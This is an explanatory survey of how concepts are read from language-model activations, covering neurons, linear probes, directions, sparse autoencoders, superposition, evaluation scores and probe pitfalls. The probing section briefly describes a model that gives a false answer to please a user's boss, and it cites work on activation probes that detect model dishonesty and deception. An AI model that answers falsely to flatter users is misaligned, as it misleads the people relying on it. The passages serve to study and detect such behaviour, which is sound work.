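# How concepts are read from neural networks: neurons, probes, directions, sparse features, subspaces and population codes

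## Activations and the forms in which they can be read

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. A large language model computes thousands of these numbers at every layer for each word of a sentence. Nobody assigned meanings to them. Training adjusted the network's weights until the outputs were good, and any meaning the intermediate numbers have is a by-product. These numbers may encode, for example, that the sentence is in French, that its tone is hostile, or that "Jordan" refers to a basketball player and not a country. Reading a concept from a network means finding what in these numbers corresponds to it.

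It is not obvious at which level of a network to look for concepts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, list several rival objects of explanation, including single neurons, learned features and the geometry of whole populations of units. They argue that researchers should treat the choice among these as a hypothesis to test, because getting a result with a tool at one level does not show that the network is organised at that level. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that studying individual neurons will reveal little if the network encodes information in combinations of dimensions that do not line up with those neurons.

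### One sentence through one layer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, called its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In the text "Michael Jordan plays", the vector at "Jordan" initially reflects only that token. Each layer's attention block moves information between positions, so the vector at "Jordan" comes to encode that the token follows "Michael". The layer's feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then processes each position separately.

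An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one position of its input. In a transformer, it is usually the value of the residual stream at that point. Each attention and MLP block computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

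Inside the MLP the arithmetic has two steps. With $x$ for the incoming vector and $y$ for the outgoing one,

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}\,x + b_{in}), \qquad y = x + W_{out}\,h + b_{out}$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero (many models use a smoother function). Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) work through the basketball player's name, and a simplified version with invented numbers goes as follows. Suppose that after attention the vector at "Jordan" is $m + j$, where $m$ and $j$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that stand for "first name Michael" and "surname Jordan". One hidden unit of the MLP has input weights $m + j$ and a bias of −1. Its output is ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. For "Michael Jackson" the same sum comes to 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the unit stays off. When the unit is on, the block adds that unit's output weights to the stream. If those weights are a vector $p$ for "plays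 basketball", the outgoing vector is $m + j + p$, and a later layer can turn the $p$ into a higher probability for the word "basketball".

That hidden unit is a neuron. An MLP typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Neurons are natural to inspect because ReLU acts on each one separately. The coordinates of the residual stream aren't special in this way, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every weight matrix connected to it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. For this reason, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for units that the architecture singles out, but some papers call any coordinate of an activation a neuron.

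### Six forms of description

A neuron is a unit of the trained network. Researchers read it by looking at which inputs make its output large. The unit in the example would look like a "Michael Jordan" neuron, though many real neurons respond to several unrelated things.

A linear probe is a classifier (or, for numerical properties, a regressor) trained on a network's activations. The researcher collects activations, labels each activation $x$ as, say, "athlete" or "not an athlete", and fits weights $w$ and a bias $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is high for the athletes. Training the probe doesn't change the network.

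A direction is a vector of length one in activation space that a researcher takes to stand for one concept. Researchers often compute the mean difference, which is the average activation with the concept present minus the average without it, and scale it to length one. They can also use this vector for steering, which means changing an activation during a run to change the model's output.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a wide network that learns a dictionary of features and rebuilds activations from a few of them at a time. Each feature has an encoder, which determines whether and how strongly the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the reconstruction when active.

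A subspace is a set of dimensions, and some variables need more than one dimension. If a network places the days of the week around a circle, picking out Thursday takes two coordinates. The subspace to look for is then a plane, which may lie at any angle to the neurons' axes.

A population code is a pattern of activity across several units. For example, three units might respond most strongly to temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees, each with a broad range. At 23 degrees, the 20-degree unit responds strongly, the 30-degree unit somewhat less and the 10-degree unit least. The three outputs together determine the temperature, though no single one does. The idea comes from neuroscience. According to Hu and colleagues, it shifted attention there from what individual cells respond to towards the information that many cells carry jointly.

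These objects overlap a good deal. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) writes a direction as a weighted sum of unit outputs, $\alpha a_i + \beta a_j + \dots$, so a single neuron is the case where every weight but one is zero. A probe's weights also define a direction, and several directions span a subspace. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treats a direction as the simplest case of a manifold, a curved, low-dimensional shape on which the activations for a continuous concept appear to lie. Many SAE features can together cover such a shape, each active in one region, much as cells do in a population code.

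A researcher can check every neuron in turn, but there are infinitely many directions, so some procedure has to choose among them. Mueller and colleagues sort these procedures by whether they need labels or a prior hypothesis. Probes need labels, and so does the mean difference, which requires examples already divided into two groups. Alignment search, which looks for the subspace that plays the role of a given variable, needs a hypothesis about what that variable is. All of these methods can find only what the researcher thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders and clustering need no labels. They return a large but finite set of unnamed candidates, and a person or another language model must then look at what activates each one and describe it. Choosing the one sparse autoencoder feature that matches a given concept still requires labelled examples.

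### Features as directions, and more of them than dimensions

Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders usually rest on one assumption, the linear representation hypothesis: concepts correspond to directions that add together in activation space. The phrase has spread quickly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using it in 2023 and 447 in 2025. In symbols, an input $\ell$ has the activation

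$$f(\ell) = z_1(\ell)\,a_1 + z_2(\ell)\,a_2 + \dots + z_m(\ell)\,a_m$$

where $z_i(\ell)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in that input and $a_i$ is a fixed vector. "Feature" here means a property of the input, such as mentioning a cat, whether or not any tool has found it. The vector $m + j + p$ from the example is a sum of this kind with three strengths equal to 1. Working out that a text is sarcastic may take many non-linear steps; the hypothesis covers only how the network stores the answer. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) adds two conditions, that the strengths are never negative and that only a few differ from zero for any one input. Sparse autoencoders look for a decomposition of the same kind.

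*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) precisely distinguishes storing a feature linearly from being able to read it linearly. Each feature has a representation vector, which the network adds to the activation, and a probe vector, which recovers the feature's strength. The two vectors can differ. If "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8), a text about a happy cat has the activation (1.6, 0.8). The activation's dot product with the cat vector is 1.6, which is too high because "happy" contributes 0.6. Its dot product with the probe vector (1, −0.75) is exactly 1, because that vector is perpendicular to "happy". For a clean reading, each probe vector must be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors may lie close to one another.

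Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, on which they represent some features that way. One good counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that the failed case was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues propose stating the hypothesis for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs, with a specified tolerance for error. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses. On either account, whether the hypothesis is true depends on which specific version is being tested.

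A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular vectors, but a network can keep more than $d$ features apart if their vectors may be slightly off perpendicular. According to a lemma in notes from York University, about $e^{\delta^2 d/4}$ randomly chosen vectors in $d$ dimensions are likely to be almost perpendicular, where $\delta$ is the largest cosine allowed between any two. With $\delta$ at 0.1, which permits angles from about 84 to 96 degrees, a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions holds about 28,000 such vectors, and one three times as wide, with 12,288 dimensions, holds about 22 trillion.

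Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, since each active feature slightly disturbs the reading of all the others. Two random vectors of length one in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 20 other features are active at strength 1, their overlaps partly cancel and shift a reading by around 0.07, which does little harm. If 2,000 are active, the shift is around 0.7 and the reading is nearly useless. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues prove that reading $m$ features linearly, with at most $k$ active together, takes a number of dimensions that grows roughly as $k^2 \log m$. Squaring $m$ roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed, while doubling $k$ roughly quadruples it. Non-linear reading needs far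 fewer dimensions, on the order of $k \log(m/k)$.

These results concern what a network could do. Whether trained language models do it is an empirical question, and so is whether superposition explains why single neurons have several meanings, as is often claimed.

### Present, used, changeable

Lee and colleagues describe another version of the hypothesis, for concepts that come in pairs such as "king" and "queen". It claims that the differences between paired words share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, and testing them separately avoids much confusion about what a result shows.

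*Lagged Coupling* (2026) calls a quantity readable if a linear decoder recovers it at better than chance. This test of whether information is present is fairly easy to pass, because a network's activations preserve a great deal about the input, and a probe can pick up a property that merely tends to accompany the one it is named for.

Researchers have to intervene on an activation to test whether the model uses the information read from it. In an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces part of one run's activation with the same part from another run and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Mueller and colleagues measure this change as an indirect effect, which is the output in the normal run minus the output after the replacement. Suppose the model gives "basketball" a probability of 0.7 after "Michael Jordan plays", and the probability drops to 0.2 when the researcher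 sets the neuron from the earlier example to its value for "Michael Jackson plays". The indirect effect is then 0.5. This shows that the neuron affects the output, but not what role it plays. A missing effect would not prove that the model doesn't use the neuron, because later parts of the network sometimes compensate for the change.

Information that a probe can decode may have no influence on a network's output, and parts of the network from which a probe can decode little may still influence it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) separates these two cases. *Lagged Coupling* sets a narrower test of whether a model uses a quantity, in which an edit along the same direction that reads the quantity must change the answer more than comparable control edits do. A model could fail that test and still use the information through another direction.

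*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) evaluates edits to activations on completeness, how fully an edit transforms the target property, and selectivity, how little it disturbs everything else. In the test sentence "the boy with the keys ___ the door", an edit that turns the subject from singular to plural is complete if an independent probe now reads the subject as plural, and selective if the probe for the number of "keys" gives the same reading as before. The paper combines the two scores, each between 0 and 1, in a harmonic mean, so a low score on either one pulls the result down. An edit with completeness 0.9 and selectivity 0.5 scores 0.64, and an edit that does nothing scores 0 even though it is perfectly selective. A weakness of this method is that it relies on further probes to determine what the edited activation contains.

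### Two scores

Studies of detection mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector with a perfect AUROC can still misclassify most of its inputs with a badly chosen threshold.

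Explained variance measures how well a reconstruction matches the original. It equals one minus the squared error divided by the original values' total squared deviation from their mean. If the values 0 and 10 are reconstructed as 1 and 9, the squared error is 2, the total squared deviation is 50, and the explained variance is 96%. Some papers instead report the remaining 4% as the fraction of variance unexplained. Neither figure measures whether the lost part affected the model's output. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists a further check, in which researchers replace the original activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

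## Single neurons as the unit of reading

To interpret a neuron, researchers first run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the neuron's output is largest. A person or a language model reads those passages and writes a short description, such as "words for loud noises". The researchers then test whether the description predicts which new passages will make the neuron fire. Finally, they ablate the neuron by fixing its output at zero or its average, and measure how the model's predictions change.

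*Sparse Transformer* (2026) contains a simple version of the prediction test. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, described each of 100 neurons based on the passages that activated it most. Using only that description, it then judged which of 20 new passages activated the neuron; half of them did. It was right 86.6% of the time for a network built to let only a few neurons fire at once, and around 61% of the time for an ordinary network that predicts text equally well. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

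Ablating one neuron often changes almost nothing, even when the neuron has a clear role. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) identifies six neurons that promote words starting with a vowel after "an" in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The neurons are spread across six layers, and removing any one of them does almost no damage. With all six removed, the model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". The paper measures such changes by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ more. The median was 4.99 after removing the six neurons, and 0.053 after keeping those six, plus four that matter on a large share of all prompts, and removing the other 86,000 or so in the same layers.

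### Why the nonlinearity matters

One can rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour, but the nonlinearity rules this out for MLP neurons. For example, if two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees before the ReLU and rotating the result back afterwards gives (1, −1) instead. This is some reason to expect training to line up meanings with individual neurons, and it doesn't apply to the residual stream's coordinates.

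Most current models use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights. For an incoming vector $x$, neuron $i$ computes

$$g_i = w^{gate}_i \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w^{up}_i \cdot x, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The output $a_i$ can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two signs (or "poles") push the residual stream in opposite directions. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, point out that $g_i$ and $u_i$ can each have either sign, and that the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions. When $g_i$ is large and positive, the output is close to the product $g_i u_i$, which equals $\frac{1}{4}[(u_i+g_i)^2-(u_i-g_i)^2]$. The positive pole thus responds to the direction $w^{up}_i + w^{gate}_i$ and the negative pole to $w^{up}_i - w^{gate}_i$. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified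 MLPs and Transcoders*, accordingly treat each neuron as two features. Someone who collects only the largest positive outputs will miss half of what the neuron does.

### The cat-and-car neuron and the inference to superposition

Many neurons respond to inputs that seem to have nothing in common, a property called polysemanticity. The best-known case is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recounts how such cases turned the field away from neurons. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to be superposition, meaning that the network had run out of neurons and was storing "car" in a combination from which later neurons could recover it.

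If that is right, the list of things that excite a neuron is partly an accident of how the network packs concepts into neurons, and researchers need another unit of analysis, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Early measurements suggested that few neurons are easy to interpret. In a 2023 study of a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric for interpretability. OpenAI's automated project of the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

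*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that superposition is only one possible explanation for the polysemanticity we observe in neurons. Suppose "cat" adds (0.6, 0.8) to the activations of two neurons and "car" adds (0.8, −0.6). The first neuron responds to both because the features aren't aligned with individual neurons. But there is no superposition, since there are only two features for two neurons and their vectors are perpendicular.

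*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* gives evidence against reading neurons one by one. It compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the principal components of its activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. The components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand.

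### Probing with k neurons

Gurnee and colleagues (2023) used sparse probing, which falls between reading a single neuron and probing all of them. They trained linear probes that could use at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, they looked for the single best neuron for a concept. If accuracy keeps rising as $k$ grows, the information is spread over a group of neurons.

A neuron can score well on this test by responding to a concept enough to separate it from other text, even if it responds mainly to something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are learned, sparse replacements for a whole MLP layer. Neurons did as well or better overall on 113 classification tasks, but consistently did worse on two-word phrases. In a further test of 1,500 such phrases, the neurons that the probe selected reached an average AUROC of 0.988. Yet in the passage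 that activated it most, a selected neuron almost never fired on the phrase, while the selected transcoder feature did so in its own top passage for 75.6% of phrases.

### The case for neurons in 2026

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They used pairs such as "The parents" (are) and "The parent" (is), in four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs per pattern for finding neurons and 40 for testing. For each neuron they multiplied the change in its activation between the two sentences by an estimate of how strongly it affects the model's preference for one verb over the other. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set every other one to its average, and computed

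$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the preference for the correct verb in the full model ($M$), with only the circuit intact ($C$), or with everything ablated ($\varnothing$). If these are 4, 3.8 and 0, faithfulness is 0.95. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating just those 200 nearly abolished the preference. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons at every token. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

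Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the MLP's outputs, which are coordinates of the residual stream. In this study, circuits of MLP outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits of neurons, as expected from the argument about the nonlinearity.

Arora and colleagues also traced how a model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons and sorted 23 of them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand because their descriptions were meaningful, so the other 234 may be harder to interpret.

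Cammarata goes further and argues that he and others misread the original evidence for superposition. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026), no later neuron reads the supposed car code out of the dog neurons, and the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape common to both. Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows related offshoots during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Superposition predicts that a smaller network will combine unrelated things, while Cammarata expects it to have coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars. He trained versions of the image model InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found the coarser concepts. With newer architectural features, but the same size and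 training data, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

The essay offers less on language models. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B classified about 90% of neuron poles as having one main job, 7% as having two related jobs and 2–4% as not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these shares depend on what counts as "one thing". Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of top models at under 0.01%.

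Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, followed with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of MoE neuron activations on each pass raised the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one with a dominant causal effect. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also ablated neurons and substituted activations simulated from the descriptions, which recovered 73% of the restorable damage where the neurons fire strongly. Finally, they used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly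 than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is the hardest of these results to get from a vague description.

### How far the evidence reaches

Testing a neuron's description against random text can miss errors. A neuron that fires only on "Thursday" might get the description "days of the week", and a judge using that description to predict where the neuron fires would still do well, since random passages rarely mention weekdays. Passages about Tuesday would expose the mistake. A judge with high accuracy can also be wrong about most of the passages it flags if the neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires on one passage in a hundred and the judge is right 95% of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, then in 10,000 passages the judge will flag 95 correctly and 495 wrongly.

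The evidence for reading single neurons is also strongest at extreme activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons' top activations were about as coherent as those of transcoder features, but much less so when sampled across the whole range. However, weak outputs can matter. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, zeroing only the negative inputs to the nonlinearity in a small set of neurons sharply damaged the model's grammar.

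*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) responds that Goodfire's 92.2% sparsity figure leaves out the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token. Once that is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. The reply also measured 23 models at the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number someone would have to read rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In Shilov and colleagues' search across ten million prompts, small groups of neurons explained at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts.

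Part of the dispute is about what should count as one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria, including a coherent set of inputs and a single causal role, and notes that a unit can meet one and fail another. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that fires both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" to the output in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

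None of this rules out superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but argues that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference. On this view, neurons can be fairly readable even though the residual stream they write to holds more features than dimensions. The 2026 results fit this view better than they fit the claim that the idea of superposition was entirely wrong.

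### Standardising the stimuli

Any description of a neuron depends on the text that researchers showed the model, an objection that testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises against both Goodfire pieces. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tries to make this dependence explicit. For a concept such as Python's `for` loop, a generator produces three sets of prompts. Set A contains real loops. Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, for instance inside a comment. Set C is ordinary code. The generator draws names, nesting and surrounding code at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files. The profile of neuron $i$ is then

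$$s_i = \frac{\bar a_i(A) - \bar a_i(B)}{\sigma_i(C)}$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's average activation and $\sigma_i(C)$ is its usual spread at that kind of position. A neuron that averages 1.1 on loops and 0.6 on the bare word, with a spread of 0.25, scores 2. The same difference in a neuron with a spread of 10 scores 0.05 and means nothing.

Wilam draws the prompts twice, with different surroundings, to measure noise. Two profiles with cosine $\cos$ are $\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$ apart, and the distance between the two draws' profiles is the noise unit. If the two draws have a cosine of 0.98, the noise unit is 0.2. Profiles from two training checkpoints with a cosine of 0.92 are then 0.4 apart, or two noise units. Nine checks precede any reading, and two of them can rule it out. These two require the profile to clearly exceed both the profile obtained after shuffling the A and B labels and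 the profile obtained by comparing two halves of the same set.

Wilam built short prompts (median 55 tokens) for 188 Python constructs and followed them through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model. The method reads one position in each prompt. The profile picked out different neurons when Wilam measured ordinary spread over broader classes of position, so the result depends on choices like this one.

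## Linear probes: training a readout and finding out what it shows

Neurons are already part of the network, but researchers have to train a separate probe for every concept they want to read. Because a probe can combine thousands of coordinates, it can find a concept that no single neuron represents. This flexibility also means a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the concept.

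### Training a probe, step by step

The first step is to decide what counts as an example of the concept. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) wanted a probe for dishonesty. A false answer can be a lie or a mistake, so they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in a neutral setting. If the model gives the Eiffel Tower's completion year correctly in that setting, but gives another year after reading that the user's boss prefers it, the second answer is a positive example.

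The next step is to collect examples with and without the concept. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write some conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm and others in which it could not. The first conversations relied too much on words that revealed the label, so the researchers had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write messages for each in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also ran a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order, and removed texts in which words like "minor" or "trivial" gave away the label.

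Positive examples for training a probe are often scarce. With one to ten positives, Tyagi and Heimersheim got better results by using every negative example they had (1,750 for spam, 340 for dishonesty) than by using equal numbers of positives and negatives. The average gain in AUROC for their five best probes was 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, but it was nearly zero with 50 or more positives. Doubling the positives with synthetic examples helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. Using synthetic examples to multiply the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes began to fit the style of the model that wrote the examples.

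The researcher also has to choose a layer, usually by cross-validation. This involves splitting the training examples into several parts, training the probe on all but one, scoring it on the part left out, and repeating until each part has been left out once. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B this way.

A text has one activation per token, while the researcher usually wants one score per text. Suppose a probe scores the four tokens of a short text at 0, 3, 0 and −1. The last-token score is −1, the mean is 0.5 and the maximum is 3. A softmax average, which weights each token by the exponential of its own score, gives about 2.7. An attention probe learns the weights separately:

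$$f(A) = \sum_{s} \frac{\exp(q \cdot a_s)}{\sum_{t}\exp(q \cdot a_t)}\;(v \cdot a_s)$$

where $a_s$ is the activation at token $s$, the vector $q$ determines how much that token counts, and $v$ determines its score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) adds up several such "heads" and first passes the activations through a small MLP, so the result is no longer a linear probe in the strict sense.

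No pooling rule is best for every task. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from attention, softmax and mean pooling, and consistently poor ones from the last token, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found the last token best for detecting environmental topics in text, and the maximum best for social and governance topics. Using the same rule in training and scoring matters more than which rule is used. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), directions fitted at the last token did worse in every case when the researchers applied them to all tokens and took the maximum. Training a probe only on final tokens does not ensure that its scores for other tokens are meaningful.

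### Many dimensions and few examples

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It turns the score into a probability, $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x_i + b)})$, and chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$L(w,b) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The first term penalises confident mistakes. For a positive example, the loss is 0.1 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. The weights $c_i$ can compensate for unequal class sizes. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, balanced weights make each positive count 350 times as much as a negative. The last term, the regularisation, penalises large probe weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

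With 300 examples in 4,096 dimensions, regularisation largely determines which probe training produces. A flat boundary in $d$ dimensions can separate up to $d + 1$ points under any labelling, unless the points are specially aligned. A probe can therefore classify all 300 training examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Infinitely many weight vectors do this, and without a regularisation penalty none is best, because multiplying a separating $w$ by ten always lowers the loss.

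The penalty favours large, consistent differences over small accidental ones. If the two classes differ by 2 along one coordinate and, by chance, by 0.1 along another, the probe can separate their scores by 2 points with a weight of 1 on the first coordinate or 20 on the second. The squared weights are 1 and 400, so the penalised probe relies almost entirely on the first. With a very strong penalty, the weights point along the mean difference between the classes. Researchers can also use a probe's weights to steer the model, but weights that read a concept well often steer it poorly, as the next section explains.

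To turn a probe's scores into decisions, the researcher needs a threshold. One way to set it is to score 1,000 held-out negatives and choose a value that only ten exceed, which gives a false-positive rate of 1%. The share of positives caught at that threshold is often a harsher test than AUROC. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations.

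The final step is to test the probe on new examples, both from the same source as the training data and from different ones. McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic text and tested on sources such as medical transcripts and real conversations with chatbots. Adding just 32 examples from a new source to the training data noticeably improved the results, so the synthetic text evidently lacked some useful information.

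### A truth probe that reads familiarity

The most common reason for a probe to fail on new data is that it has learned to read a correlate of the concept. Consider a probe for truth, trained on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Estonia". The true sentences are also the ones that the model has seen more often. Suppose the activations have two relevant coordinates, one for truth and a larger one for familiarity:

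| Sentence | Activation | Score with $w = (1, 3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| True and familiar | (1, 3) | 10 |
| False and unfamiliar | (−1, −3) | −10 |
| True but unfamiliar | (1, −3) | −8 |
| False but familiar | (−1, 3) | 8 |

If the training set contains only the first two kinds, a penalised logistic regression will point along (1, 3), because the two classes differ in that direction. Its AUROC is 1 on held-out sentences of the same two kinds. On the other two kinds, such as "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the AUROC is 0 because every false sentence scores higher than every true one, even though the first coordinate still separates true sentences from false ones. If the researcher trains on equal numbers of all four kinds, familiarity no longer helps to predict the label, and the weight on it falls to zero.

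Real truth probes have the same problem. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), an influential early study, concluded from probes and interventions that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of statements linearly. It also raised the concern that probes might confuse true text with likely text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a test set designed to separate the two, in which the model is given earlier examples that make a false answer more probable than the true one. It uses similar test sets to separate truth from two other correlates, agreement with the persona the model is playing and compliance with instructions.

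Other tests use kinds of statements that a probe should handle if it reads truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports in its review of past work that earlier truth probes failed on negated sentences. A probe that responds to familiar pairings such as "Paris" and "France" would make this mistake, because adding "not" leaves the pairing in place. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a probe on statements that are neither true nor false. The probe separated true from false statements well, but it also confidently classified the "neither" statements as true or false, even with an added procedure for flagging inputs that fit neither class. However, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though on some topics they did worse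 with "or".

If a concept and its correlate never vary independently in a dataset, no amount of held-out data from the same source can show which of the two a probe reads. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies an extreme case, in which the truth exactly determined the answer the model was instructed to give. After the researchers added contexts in which the truth and the instructed answer disagreed, a new probe recovered the truth from the final layer with an AUROC of 1.000. The new probe was also trained on more data, which may explain part of the improvement.

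Probes for concepts other than truth can also fail because they learn correlates of the concept. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. Performance dropped by 37.9% on writing from other collections, apparently because the probes had picked up on the language and topic of the texts.

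A probe can miss a direction that generalises even when the training data contains one. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) computed the principal components of the training activations and searched for a small set of them to train on. With 8 to 15 well-chosen components, a probe trained on the original data nearly matched one trained on the new data. But the search used labels from the new data to choose the components, so the result is better evidence that a transferable probe exists than a way to find one without those labels.

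### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe with enough capacity and training data can learn a task that the network never learned, as long as the activations preserve the input. For example, a probe could label words as nouns, verbs and so on by recognising each word and memorising its usual label, even if the network represented nothing about grammar.

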